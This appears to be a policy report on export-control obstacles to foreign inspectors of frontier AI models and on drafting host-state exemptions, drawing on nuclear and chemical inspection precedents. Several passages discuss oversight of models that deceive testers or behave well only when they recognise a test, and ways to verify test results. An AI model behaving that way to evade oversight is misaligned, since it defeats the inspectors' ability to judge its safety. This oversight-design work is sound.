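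Once a license arrives, Geneva is better. The lab needs one license for the authority instead of seven for individuals, and a new French inspector can start without another application. The Iranian-born Canadian has to go through a check because Iran probably still regards her as a citizen, so she may not be a national "exclusively" of a favored country. But if the green-card holder lives in Geneva for years, the United States may decide that she has abandoned her permanent residency, and she would then count as a Chinese national.

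As in Texas, officials on loan from their governments may not qualify as permanent and regular employees. Section 734.20 covers the authority's own staff but not its member governments, so the authority would need US permission to send Brasília or Tokyo any part of its report that explained how the lab had trained the model. It would be safer to send them the test results and keep the technical annex in Geneva. Swiss law would probably require little more unless the material was on the Swiss control list.

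The strongest reason to base the authority in Geneva is that its non-American staff could keep working during a legal dispute with Washington, if Switzerland let them and the authority already held a copy of the weights on its own computers. A letter from Washington could not disable that copy. The letter could still make further use unlawful under US law, since § 734.20 requires that the authority "is authorized" to receive the technology, which may mean that its permission has to remain in force. BIS could punish the lab for later transfers, and American inspectors would risk prosecution at home.

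A lab would have good reason to refuse such a copy, because each copy gives thieves another target. The copy would also soon be out of date. An authority that had held only Mythos 5 since June would have been examining a superseded model by September.

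## How inspectors of earlier international bodies were exempted or blocked

An authority that waits for licenses in Texas, or hopes to keep a copy in Geneva, depends on one government's goodwill. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites have had a similar problem for decades, and the United States has written exemptions for some of them. Most of these exemptions are in § 740.11 of the EAR, known as License Exception GOV.

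Three of the bodies it names carry out inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and Euratom does similar work in the European Union. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The table follows eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, as in force in June 2026.

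| Paragraph and recipient | Goods and software | Technology | What the United States kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) IAEA and Euratom | Yes, for safeguards | No | Encryption items and the most sensitive goods |
| (b) US agencies and their programs with foreign partners | Yes | Yes | In joint programs, items controlled because of chemical or biological weapons |
| (c) Friendly governments, and civil bodies made up only of them | Yes | Yes | Encryption, cybersecurity and nuclear items, and the most sensitive goods |
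| (d) OPCW | Yes | Yes, for running equipment, training inspectors and inspecting sites | Samples taken in the United States, and some military items |
| (e) International Space Station | Certain space hardware | No | Anything the station does not need at short notice |

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors may learn

Paragraph (a) authorizes exports of "commodities or software" to the IAEA and Euratom for "official international safeguards use". An American company can send a surveillance camera and its software to Vienna, and the IAEA can take them to any country it inspects if it keeps control of them and returns them afterward. The paragraph does not allow the company to explain how it makes the camera. That omission is weak evidence of how the United States treats nuclear know-how, because the Energy Department controls most of it under separate rules.

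If BIS copied paragraph (a) for an AI authority, the exemption would cover model weights only if they counted as software. BIS put them in the technology group in 2025, so the exemption would not cover them.

Paragraph (a) mostly sets limits by destination, but one restriction depends on nationality. Nationals of a group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea may not "physically or computationally access" a computer without BIS's permission if parts exported under the exception have raised its performance above a set level. BIS was therefore restricting computer access by nationality well before 2026, as a condition on exported hardware.

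Paragraph (d), on chemical inspections, goes much further. It covers "controlled technology relating to a CWC inspection site", including technology released in three ways:

- foreign nationals on the inspection team looking at equipment or facilities of US origin
- "oral communication" to those foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad
- use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the U.S."

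The first two are almost the same acts that the EAR define as a release. An OPCW inspector from Germany can walk through a chemical plant in Texas, ask an engineer how a process works and get an answer without anyone needing a license. So can a Chinese or Iranian inspector, because the paragraph does not restrict what team members may see and hear based on their nationality. In the earlier example of a ten-member authority, an exemption in these words would give all ten members access to the model's technology, compared with three under a rule like the June 2026 order.

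The part about personal knowledge would matter to an authority that oversees several labs. Suppose an inspector learns at a lab in San Francisco that a certain way of rewarding a model teaches it to hide its mistakes. Wording like this would let her look for the same flaw at a lab in London. The first lab might object, with some justification, that she was using its unpublished methods to help a competitor.

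The United States kept control over other parts of a chemical inspection. The exemption does not cover samples that inspectors collect on American soil. It also depends on strict protection of confidential business information, and it covers exports to the OPCW but not to its member governments. Technology under the ITAR needs separate handling, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot waive another department's rules. A BIS handbook advises companies to identify such technology, along with their own trade secrets, before an inspection. A US government "Host Team" accompanies the inspectors, and by law the President can refuse an inspection if it may threaten national security.

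The United States was willing to let foreign inspectors learn things at a chemical plant but not leave with samples, which are the closest equivalent to a copy of a model's weights. It might accept the same terms for AI, letting inspectors study a model on site but not take a copy, more readily than a request to store the weights in Geneva.

Paragraph (d) is so generous because an earlier treaty, the Convention, obliges the United States to admit inspectors from many countries, and inspections would hardly work if each question to an engineer needed a license. But the paragraph is only a regulation, so BIS could narrow it without asking the OPCW. BIS amended § 740.11 eleven times between 2014 and 2024.

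### Exemptions for friendly governments and joint programs

Paragraph (c) covers "cooperating governments", which are mostly US allies, plus Singapore and Taiwan. Apart from the exclusions, it applies to "all items" for an agency's official use within its government's territory, and the EAR's definition of "items" includes technology. If BIS put model weights back on the control list, AISI could therefore receive them in London as a British government body, unless the new entry ruled this out. The paragraph did not help in June 2026, because Lutnick's order required an individual license.

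An international body can qualify too, but only if every member is a cooperating government. BIS says the European Space Agency could qualify, but the United Nations and the World Bank do not. An authority made up of Forethought's nine founding members would probably qualify. The ten-member authority would not, because Brazil and China are not cooperating governments, and even the British and French members could then not use the paragraph when they acted for the authority.

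Paragraph (c) excludes cybersecurity items and controlled encryption technology, so it might not cover some of the testers' hacking tests or their checks on a lab's security.

Paragraph (b) offers a less obvious route. It allows exports that support a US government program with a foreign government or international organization, if all of these conditions hold:

- the program is authorized by law and the President can control it by other means
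- the agreement is in force, or the arrangement is operating
- the head of the responsible US agency, or a delegate, authorizes the exporter in writing
- the exporter has a contract with a US agency to provide the items
- BIS does not control the items because of chemical or biological weapons

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could in principle contract with a lab to provide a model for tests under an agreement with the authority. This would need no new exemption, but the written authorization has to include any limits on releasing technology to foreigners, so a US agency would decide what the foreign inspectors saw. The last condition would also close this route for any model that BIS controlled because it could help someone make a pathogen, which is the kind of model the authority most needs to test.

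### Whether UN immunity would cover a model

A body inside the United Nations could claim stronger protection than an exception that BIS can rewrite. Section 7 of the *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of the UN*, adopted in 1946, exempts the organization from "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports" for "articles imported or exported by the United Nations for its official use". The United States joined the convention in 1970.

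An "article" is normally a physical thing. A United Nations Secretariat study of practice deals with articles in its discussion of customs duties, next to the resale of imported goods. A drive that contains model weights is an article, so section 7 might help a UN body carry it out of the United States. The word is harder to apply to a file sent over a network, and it does not cover an engineer's explanation.

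When a lab shows its training code to a UN inspector, the lab is the exporter, and it has no immunity. The UN could argue that its own exemption means little if nobody may supply it, but a lab's managers would risk prison to test that argument. In License Exception GOV, BIS points out that the UN does not qualify as a cooperating government. BIS would have had little reason to do so if it thought that exports to the UN never needed a license, which suggests that it would reject the UN's argument.

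Moving the authority to Geneva would not avoid the problem. Switzerland's 1946 arrangement with the UN lifts Swiss export restrictions on articles for official use, on the understanding that the UN will help obtain the consent of any other state concerned, which for an American model would be the United States.

Immunity is more useful once the authority has the material, because it does not oblige a lab to show an inspector its training code. The 1946 convention makes documents held by the UN inviolable and protects UN officials from legal action over their official work. It could keep the host state's police away from a copy of the weights in the authority's archive, and protect an inspector who had already read the code.

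Bodies outside the UN have less protection in the United States. Swaine (2016) explains in a legal memo that the country has joined the treaty on the UN's immunity but not the one for its specialized agencies. Without a treaty, an organization relies on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. The President decides by executive order which bodies the Act covers, and can withdraw its privileges the same way. The Act protects property from search and confiscation and gives relief from customs duties, but does not lift export controls.

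When Swaine wrote, American courts disagreed about whether the Act gave international organizations full immunity from lawsuits. The Supreme Court decided in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that it gives them only the immunity foreign governments have, so people can sue them over commercial activities. Inspecting a model is hardly a commercial activity, so an authority would probably keep its immunity for that work, but the lab would still have no immunity.

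### The computers WIPO sent to North Korea and Iran

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN's patent and trademark agency in Geneva, had a dispute with the US government in 2012 over how far such immunity goes. Since at least 2000, WIPO had supplied computers to the patent offices of North Korea and Iran as technical assistance, apparently without the knowledge of most of its member states.

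After the shipments became public, WIPO commissioned a review by Stig Edqvist, a Swedish police detective, and John Barker, an export-control lawyer in Washington. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *Review Of WIPO Shipments To Iran, North Korea Issued*, much of the equipment was ordinary office hardware, but North Korea had received a network firewall whose export the United States controlled for reasons of national security, terrorism and encryption. The reviewers concluded that Iran and North Korea could not legally have bought most, and perhaps any, of the American equipment themselves.

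WIPO replied that US law did not bind an international organization. In an account published by IPWatchdog (2016), a former WIPO insider recalled that its director general, Francis Gurry, had told him he did not care what the United States thought. According to The Daily Signal, which wanted Washington to press its claim, the reviewers wrote that only the United States could determine whether WIPO's immunities blocked enforcement of US export law and whether they also protected outside contractors. There is no public sign that the United States took WIPO to court, so the question stayed open.

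That September, WIPO announced that the UN's sanctions committee for North Korea had found nothing in the Security Council's resolutions that prohibited WIPO's assistance. *UN Clears WIPO Shipments To Iran* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2012) reports that the committee for Iran also cleared the shipments, but said WIPO should have consulted it earlier.

WIPO stopped the shipments anyway. IPWatchdog's *WIPO Responds on Sending Computers to North Korea, Iran* (2012) reports that by July, two months before the committees ruled, WIPO had ordered a stop to providing computer hardware in its assistance programs. The United States, a WIPO member, then demanded monthly internal reviews of projects in sanctioned countries and spoke of what WIPO needed to do to remain a "viable organisation". Intellectual Property Watch reported that Gurry also refused to let two senior officials brief a committee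 of the US House of Representatives, which accused him of obstruction.

WIPO's immunity was useful because it could get the computers through ordinary suppliers, who had little reason to ask where the equipment would end up. An authority cannot get a closed model that way, because it needs the active help of the developer, who will consult lawyers first. The reviewers recommended that WIPO require contractors to obtain any necessary export licenses. An AI developer would be in the same position as those contractors, and would need the exemption more than the authority does.

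### How states refuse inspectors

A host state can also keep inspectors out without using export law. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) requires the IAEA to get Iran's consent before assigning an inspector there. Iran can object when an inspector is proposed or "at any other time" after accepting one, and Article 9 does not require it to give a reason. The IAEA must then propose someone else, and if repeated refusals would impede inspections, its director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors. Dawn reported that other states can generally veto inspectors under their own agreements.

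On September 16, 2023, Iran used this power to withdraw its acceptance of several inspectors. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. The removed inspectors included experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Grossi condemned the decision but conceded that the agreement formally permitted it.

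The IAEA would not say how many inspectors it had lost. Diplomats put the number at slightly more than a handful, according to *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*. In December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said Iran accepted 120 inspectors, Iran International reported. Removing six or seven would have cut that total by only about 5%, but the core group had numbered around 20. A guaranteed minimum number of inspectors would have done little to protect the IAEA from this.

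An AI authority could be even more vulnerable to a host state's objections to particular inspectors. Suppose it has 30 inspectors, and four of them can interpret a model's activations. If the state objected to those four, the other 26 could keep working, but the authority could no longer check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test.

Iran chose which inspectors to bar by their nationality. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, reportedly said that they came from three European countries whose political behavior had been harsh. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Director General Rafael Grossi called this link between inspectors and their governments' politics "extreme and unjustified", because it made the agency's technical work depend on what those governments said about Iran. Eslami replied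 that Iran was within its rights.

The United States joined France, Germany and Britain in criticizing Iran in the *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), published by the German Federal Foreign Office. Less than three years later, the United States required a license for every foreign tester of two Anthropic models. Unlike Iran, which had a treaty duty to let the IAEA do its work, the United States had no such duty to AISI or the European Commission.

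The IAEA's remedy was slow. Its Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals in June 2024, almost nine months after they happened (IAEA, 2024). A year later, the agency stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel and then the United States attacked the country (IAEA, 2025). Murphy (2026) reported on November 19, 2026, that Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed nuclear sites.

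The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors somewhat better protection. A state can reject people on the OPCW's list in advance, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection. The United States has kept its right to reject inspectors in advance, and Congress has told the President to give great weight to any risk that a person's presence would pose to national security or the country's economic well-being. The economic ground could apply to almost any inspector who understands a frontier lab's methods.

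### The International Space Station

The best-documented joint project is the International Space Station, where American and Russian staff have worked together for decades. Paragraph (e) of License Exception GOV covers only certain space hardware that the station needs within 45 days, and lets exporters send it to launch sites in France, Japan, Kazakhstan and Russia. If a launch is delayed, the hardware can stay at or near the site for six months, which can be extended once by another six. Russia was still on the list in June 2026, but separate US controls on Russia may prevent anyone from using the exemption there.

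The International Space Station's 1998 intergovernmental agreement obliges each partner to hand over the technical data that both sides consider necessary for their work. But no partner has to transfer anything in breach of its own laws, so national export controls still apply. The agreement also obliges partners to deal with requests quickly, which means governments should apply those controls without needless delay.

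Under the agreement, partners normally put no export-control markings on the data they share to connect modules and keep the crew safe. They can mark detailed design and manufacturing data as restricted, and the recipient must then respect the restrictions. A Russian engineer can learn where an American module's cables connect and what might start a fire without learning how to build the module.

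A joint AI lab could adopt a similar division, sharing test results and incident reports freely but restricting training methods more tightly. This division would work less well for safety staff. A space module is safe to connect if it meets an agreed specification, but nobody can yet write a specification that guarantees an AI model will behave safely. To find out why a model deceives its testers, inspectors may need the kind of design details that the space station's partners were free to restrict.

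BIS has also determined that agreements NASA makes under its founding statute meet the legal test for joint programs in paragraph (b), so NASA's partners do not have to argue that each one qualifies. The section contains no such determination for CAISI's agreements.

### Measuring uranium and reading a model

Nuclear inspectors mostly measure quantities of material. Under Iran's agreement with the IAEA, their main method is accounting for nuclear material, and the technical result is a figure for how much is missing, with a margin of error. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If Iran considers a design especially sensitive, it can insist that inspectors examine it on Iranian premises. Chemical inspectors likewise compare what a plant holds and produces with what its owner has declared.

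Parts of AI oversight resemble this. Inspectors can count chips, compare a data center's electricity use with the lab's declared training runs, and check that the lab deployed the model they tested. Foreign staff could probably do most of this work without a license, since it reveals little about how to build a model. Such checks may expose a secret training run, but the members cannot learn from them whether a declared model is safe.

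Weights also differ from uranium because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. An audit would eventually find that five kilograms of uranium were missing, but nothing is missing from a lab after someone copies its model. A host state therefore cannot rely on a later audit to catch a dishonest inspector, so it has a stronger reason to control access beforehand.

Nuclear inspection also requires expertise, however. Grossi was so concerned about the inspectors Iran removed because they understood enrichment. But they arrived with most of that knowledge, whereas an AI inspector has to learn much of what she needs from the lab, whose methods are secret and change with each model.

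Reading sensitive material on the owner's premises, as Iran's agreement allows, would reduce the risk of theft. It would not satisfy the EAR, because letting a foreign national read controlled code is an export even in the lab's office. The chemical inspectors' exemption deals with the export problem. The two precedents would support letting foreign inspectors study a model on the lab's computers without taking a copy away.

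Neither precedent involved access on the scale that an AI authority would need. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits routine inspections at most commercial plants to between one and four days, which restricts how much an inspector can learn about a company's processes. Staff who monitor the training of frontier models would be in the lab for years.

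## Writing an exemption, and preparing for its failure

Safety staff would spend years inside a frontier lab, so the host state takes a bigger risk by exempting them than it would by exempting chemical inspectors. Nobody can use an exemption until the host accepts it, so the drafter has to answer the host's objections as well as meet the authority's needs.

### The case for and against exempting safety staff

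The host state's main worry is espionage. An inspector who reads a lab's training code learns how to build the model, and she still knows how when her term ends. Her own government may ask what she saw, offer her a better job, or threaten her relatives. She might also copy the weights, and a later audit would not reveal the copy.

Some Americans have long had the same worry about the United Nations, that its staff might serve their home governments. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *It's Time to Curb U.N.-Based Spies* argued that the United States need not allow UN personnel unlimited travel. Until 1994, a US statute also required the State Department to put foreign employees of the UN Secretariat under the same restrictions as their home country's diplomats, unless the department waived them, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019).

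The host can also argue that it has to act fast. In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer explains the government's side of the June 2026 order, which is that if a model may be dangerous in foreign hands, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. An exemption would remove that option for the people with the deepest access.

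The authority's best argument for an exemption is that overseers whom the host selects are not independent. A host that licenses each inspector separately can approve the agreeable ones quickly and leave the others waiting, without ever having to shut down an inspection. The other members would then depend on the host's word about a model that the host may want for its own army or economy.

Many of the host's own citizens are capable of honest work, but the inspectors also have to convince governments that don't trust the host. An American inspector who reports something embarrassing can face prosecution or lose her security clearance at home.

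On espionage, the authority can point out that the lab already trusts many people with its secrets. Suppose that 1,000 employees can access the weights and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. Adding thirty equally reliable inspectors would raise it to 9.8%. If pressure from their governments made each inspector twenty times as likely to leak, the chance would be 14.8%.

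These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides disagree about. The risk depends much more on how likely each inspector is to leak than on the number of inspectors. Vetting and a ban on taking copies away both reduce that likelihood. A rule against every foreign person treats a British tester and a Chinese intelligence officer alike, so the espionage argument is a better case for careful vetting than for an order like the one in June. The argument is strongest against an inspector whom a rival government appoints and pays, and a joint project with China would have to accept some of that risk or give up on equal oversight.

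### Whom and what to exempt

An exemption can cover the organization, a list of people or a set of tasks.

Exempting the organization is simplest for the authority. A new inspector can start work on her first day, and the lab doesn't have to work out her nationality. Commerce did something similar on June 26, when it cleared whole institutions along with their foreign employees. But under this kind of exemption the host has no say over whom the authority hires, and officials on loan may not count as employees unless the text includes them.

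With a list of vetted people, the host knows exactly who will see the model. But the host can also strike off the few specialists who understand the most, as Iran did with nuclear inspectors. A drafter can reduce this risk by letting the host object only once, before the authority appoints someone, and requiring it to give reasons.

An exemption that lists permitted tasks is the easiest kind for a lab's lawyers to apply, because they can check whether "reading training code" is on the list, but it also goes out of date fastest. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense institute RUSI, warns that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, and notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Because a fixed list is too narrow and a vague phrase causes disputes, the exemption should state the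 purpose of the access and give the current tasks as examples.

The best exemption would combine the three by naming the authority as a lawful recipient, covering every vetted inspector, and letting them see, hear and read what they need on the lab's premises. It has to name the authority because the authority is a foreign person under the EAR and could itself count as the recipient of what an American inspector sees. The exemption should also exclude copies, as the chemical inspectors' exemption excludes samples.

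Vetting should replace nationality as the test for access. US rules already allow this for some organizations abroad, which can screen staff for contacts with embargoed countries. A panel of three could do the vetting, with one member from the host, one from the authority, and a third whom both accept. This would be slower than leaving the vetting to either side, but neither would have a veto. If the host vetted staff alone, it would still decide which foreign nationals get access, while vetting by the authority alone would require the host to trust an institution partly run by its rivals.

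### Notice, letters and a stop on training

A standstill clause keeps existing access in place for a fixed time after the host announces a new control. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticized the June order, considers it a basic requirement of the rule of law that people know the rules and can adjust to them beforehand.

The standstill has to be long enough for inspectors to get licenses before it ends. The average wait for an export license was 62 days in 2025, so a 30-day standstill would leave inspectors without access for about a month. Ninety days would cover an average application, though not the waits of a year or more that some companies report. The host will want an exception for emergencies. Letting it suspend a named inspector immediately, for a few days and on specific grounds, is reasonable, but letting it suspend all inspectors in any emergency would defeat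 the purpose of the standstill.

The State Department once accepted a similar procedure for UN visas. The memorandum *Implementation of the Headquarters Agreement and Section 6 Reservation* (Lourie 1953) set out the steps for refusing a visa on security grounds. The Secretary of State or the acting secretary had to review each case. Before the refusal, the department then sent its reasons to the US representative at the UN, who could tell the UN Secretary-General their substance without revealing the source. This shows that a government can explain a security decision without exposing its informants. However, the procedure was only an internal instruction, and the representative could choose to keep the reasons to himself.

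US law already requires some notice of new export rules, but not to the authority. The President must tell two committees of Congress in advance about proposed changes to the EAR and explain them, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4821*. A letter to one company doesn't change the regulations, so it probably doesn't trigger this duty. The exemption must therefore explicitly cover company-specific letters. Commerce could still use such letters to stop sales to a lab's customers, but the letters wouldn't apply to the authority's accredited staff.

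The toughest clause would stop training when inspectors lose access. This would give the host a reason to keep them at work, because shutting them out would also halt a project it wants. The clause could also be enforced without a court. With a three-day grace period, an order like the one in June, which lasted 18 days, would have stopped training for 15 days.

The host will object that a rival could catch up during those 15 days, and that a member government could recall its inspectors to force a stop. To prevent the latter, the clause should count only access that the host or the lab has taken away. It should also not apply to models already in use, since hospitals or power companies may depend on them. Its main weakness is that the data center is on the host's territory, so the host could order the lab to keep going. The other members would then need a technical means of stopping it, such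 as the kill switches in Forethought's proposal.

The host can also simply ask a lab to withhold a model, as the White House did in September, so the authority needs a contract as well as an exemption. In the contract, the lab would promise to provide each model, tell the authority about any government request to withhold it, and challenge unlawful orders in court. Microsoft has made a promise like the last one. According to RUSI, it tried to reassure Brussels by publicly committing to go to court if a government ordered it to cut off its European services.

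### Model wording

For the ten-member authority, which needs six members for a decision, a clause on access could read:

> An inspector accredited by the Authority may see, hear, read and discuss any technology, source code or software that she needs to assess a Project model, whatever her nationality and whoever pays her salary. Neither the Laboratory nor the Authority needs an export license for this purpose. She may not take a copy of the weights or training code from the sites in Annex 1.

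The words "whoever pays her salary" bring in officials on loan. "Export license" covers the ITAR as well as the EAR, so the State Department would have to change its rules too. A clause on new controls could read:

> No new license requirement applies to an accredited inspector or to the Authority until 90 days after the Host State has given the Authority the requirement's text and the reasons for it. This includes a requirement that the Host State imposes by notice to a single company. The Host State may immediately suspend a named inspector for up to 72 hours if it states specific grounds. Only the Review Panel may extend the suspension.

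And a clause on training:

> If, for more than 72 hours, an act of the Host State or the Laboratory leaves fewer than six inspectors with full access to a model in training, the Laboratory shall stop training that model until six have full access again.

A host may well accept the first clause and refuse the third. If so, the authority should at least insist that training cannot begin until the host has written the exemption into its export regulations.

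### Why the promise may not bind in US law

A host agreement can bind the United States under international law and still leave a lab's managers open to prosecution. US courts apply an international promise directly only if it is self-executing, meaning it works as domestic law without further legislation. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for Congress, explains that a promise that isn't self-executing leaves existing US law in force. If the access clause were not self-executing, the lab would still need a license under the EAR.

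The effect also depends on who approved the agreement:

| Form of agreement | Who approves it | Can it override the 2018 export-control statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in the US sense | The President and two-thirds of the Senate | Yes, if self-executing |
| Agreement with approval by statute | The President and both houses of Congress | Yes, if self-executing or if the statute puts it into effect |
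| Agreement by the President alone | The President | Probably not, since the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce |

Few multilateral treaties are self-executing, and the Senate often attaches a declaration that a treaty is not. The US Supreme Court (2008) considered this question in *Medellín v. Texas*, the case of a Mexican citizen on death row. An international court had ruled that the United States must review his conviction, but the Supreme Court held that the ruling was not enforceable law in Texas, even though the President had issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. The Court also gives "great weight" to the government's reading of a treaty. In a dispute over a letter like Lutnick's, the administration that sent the letter would therefore have a strong influence on how the host agreement was interpreted.

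When a self-executing agreement conflicts with a statute of equal rank, US courts follow the later one. This could help the authority at first, because a self-executing agreement that Congress approved in, say, 2028 should prevail over a letter from Commerce, which rests on a 2018 statute. But Congress could override the agreement with a new statute in 2029.

Congress would have to make clear that it meant to override a treaty, as the government learned in 1988. Congress had passed a law against offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in the United States, and the Justice Department sued to close the PLO's mission to the UN in New York. The judge refused to order the closure. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*, he found that the 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters obliged the United States to give the PLO access.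 The new law applied "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary", but Congress had not clearly meant to override the agreement, because the law mentioned neither it nor treaties in general. The government decided not to appeal.

Congress approved the UN headquarters agreement by joint resolution, an advantage that an authority might lack. But Congress also attached a security reservation. Section 6 of the resolution, which the Heritage Foundation quotes, provides that nothing in the agreement weakens the right of the United States "to safeguard its own security". It also preserves full US control over foreigners' entry to any place beyond the headquarters district and its surroundings.

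The United States has refused visas on security grounds despite the agreement. Michigan Public (2026) lists several Iranian and Russian officials and the former Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat among those refused. PBS reported that in August 2025 the State Department announced it would deny and revoke visas for Palestinian officials before the UN General Assembly, though it exempted the Palestinian mission in New York. The Palestinians first responded by asking the chair of a UN committee to use his good offices, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2025).

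A reservation as broad as section 6 would make an AI exemption almost worthless, because every frontier model has some bearing on security. If Congress insists on a reservation, the reservation should apply only to named individuals, for stated reasons and a limited time.

A regulation is the quickest way to make the promise effective. Commerce can already write exemptions, and it did so for the chemical inspectors. But it can repeal a regulation without consulting the authority. A statute is safer, and Congress has legislated for allies before. According to CounselStack, in 2023 it added the United Kingdom and Australia alongside Canada in a provision of the arms-export law. An authority should ask for a regulation first, so that work can start, and a statute soon afterward.

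The statute should also limit withdrawal. Mulligan notes that a President can generally end an agreement he made alone. The Justice Department has argued that he can also leave one that Congress approved, unless the approving statute restricts him. When Congress authorized membership in the World Health Organization, it provided for one year's notice of withdrawal. A similar period would give inspectors time to finish their current work and members time to decide whether to move the project.

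### Who could enforce it

The lab is the obvious party to go to court, since it needs the license and faces the penalties, but it also needs the government's goodwill for its next model. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic chose to work with the government in June instead of suing. A duty to challenge unlawful orders would make it harder for a lab to give in quietly, though its lawyers could still argue the case halfheartedly.

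The authority could sue only if US law gave it the right to, and Congress has exempted export controls from the ordinary rules of judicial review. The implementing statute should therefore allow the authority and its inspectors to ask a court for an urgent ruling. They might also have to accept that the government can sue them over the same clause.

Member states could use arbitration. The UN's headquarters agreement sends disputes to three arbitrators for a final decision, and in 1988 the International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to take part. But a judge in the United States held that he couldn't order his government to arbitrate, because that decision belonged to the executive. An arbitration award would put political pressure on the host but might never restore a staff member's access to the authority's systems.

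Courts sometimes reject security measures. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the ruling came more than two months after the designation and did not end the dispute. An authority that had lost access to a training run could not wait that long. The exemption is most useful as a defense that a lab's lawyers can rely on within the hour, which is another reason to put it in the regulations.

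### Working without the exemption

If the exemption fails, the authority can still learn something by the following methods, provided that the host allows some kind of testing and foreign staff can lawfully receive the results.

| Method | What it preserves | What the foreign staff can no longer verify |
|---|---|---|
| Host nationals run tests that others design | Foreign expertise in choosing and writing tests | That the team ran each test as written and reported every result |
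| On-site terminals return only results | Direct control over which tests run, and when | That the terminal uses the real model, and why the model failed |
| A cleared subgroup reports to the full body | Full inspection by a few members | That the subgroup's conclusion follows from the evidence |
| The lab seals its records for later inspection | Evidence of what happened during the gap | Anything in time to prevent harm |

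**Host nationals could run the tests.** A Korean specialist might write a test for deception using an open model, and two American colleagues would run it on the closed one. The weak point is that the authority would rely on the Americans to report the results accurately. It can check this by including models in which it has planted faults. If the American team hides 30% of bad results at random, the chance that it would report all of ten planted faults is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the authority would very probably catch it. But a team that hid only one important result, and could tell it from the planted ones, would pass this check.

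The specialist also can't freely follow up on an odd score, because her colleagues would need a license to tell her about the part of the model that produced it.

An inspector using a terminal in the lab chooses an analysis and sees only the scores. The computer can examine the model's weights and activations without showing them to her. Under BIS's older view, this should involve no release, as long as the scores reveal nothing about how to build the model. An order that treats any use of a model as an export would cover the terminal too, so the authority should ask BIS for a written opinion beforehand.

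The lab could connect the terminal to a safer model than the one it is training. To prevent this, the lab can publish a hash of the weights each time it saves a version. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so host nationals can check it against the file the terminal uses. The lab will also limit the number of analyses, since a large enough set of scores could reveal the model's structure. That limit makes the work harder for an inspector who doesn't yet know what she is looking for.

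A **cleared subgroup** could inspect everything and tell the other members whether the model passed, how confident the subgroup is, and whether anyone in it disagrees. In the ten-member authority, the subgroup would be the two Americans, the green-card holder, and anyone who already has a license. All the members should agree on the format of the report in advance, because an improvised explanation may contain controlled details. If no one else has a license, seven members would be voting on the word of three people tied to the host state, so the authority should get licenses for a few foreign members before it needs them.

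Of the two methods, the cleared subgroup can find more, but a suspicious member would accept the terminal more readily because that member's own inspector chooses the tests. Using both would cover some of the gaps. Neither is enough to justify approving a new and more capable model if members already suspect the host of hiding something. In that case, the authority should withhold approval until its inspectors have access again.

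### Warning signs

The June order followed an executive order on early government access by only ten days, so an authority can't count on a long warning. It should assign someone to watch for these signs:

- The host asks to see new models before the authority does. Find out how many days that leaves for the authority's own tests.
- Officials begin to choose which companies get a new model, as the White House did in the summer of 2026.
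- The lab withholds a model or answers requests more slowly, without giving a legal reason. Ask in writing whether a government has contacted it.
- Officials tell the press that foreign spies could use a particular model, or that someone has got around its safeguards.
- Congress receives notice of a change to the EAR that mentions models, weights or remote access.
- Inspectors of one nationality wait longer than others for visas or licenses.
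- The lab suddenly asks for inspectors' citizenship records, though it has had years to collect them.

Any one of these may be harmless. If two or three appear within a month, the authority should check that its fallback accounts work and ask the lab to seal a copy of its current training records.

### A drill for the day of the order

Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday evening. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo, and had switched off both models by midnight, according to the R Street Institute. An authority should rehearse the same situation at least once a year, late on a Friday and without warning the inspectors.

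The table shows how many of the ten members keep full access if the office is in the United States and the order covers every foreign person. It assumes that Commerce does not treat the Americans as acting for a foreign body.

| What the authority has prepared | After one hour | After one day | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; inspectors use the same login system as customers | 3 | 0, because the lab has shut the system down | 0 to 3 |
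| Separate accounts, with each inspector's legal status on file | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| An exemption in the host agreement only | 3 | 3 | 3, or 10 if Commerce accepts it |
| An exemption in US regulations that also covers letters | 10 | 10 | 10, unless the host revokes visas or changes the rule |

The separate accounts in the second row cost almost nothing. They keep the authority from losing all access because a lab can't tell its customers apart, though they don't help the seven foreign members.

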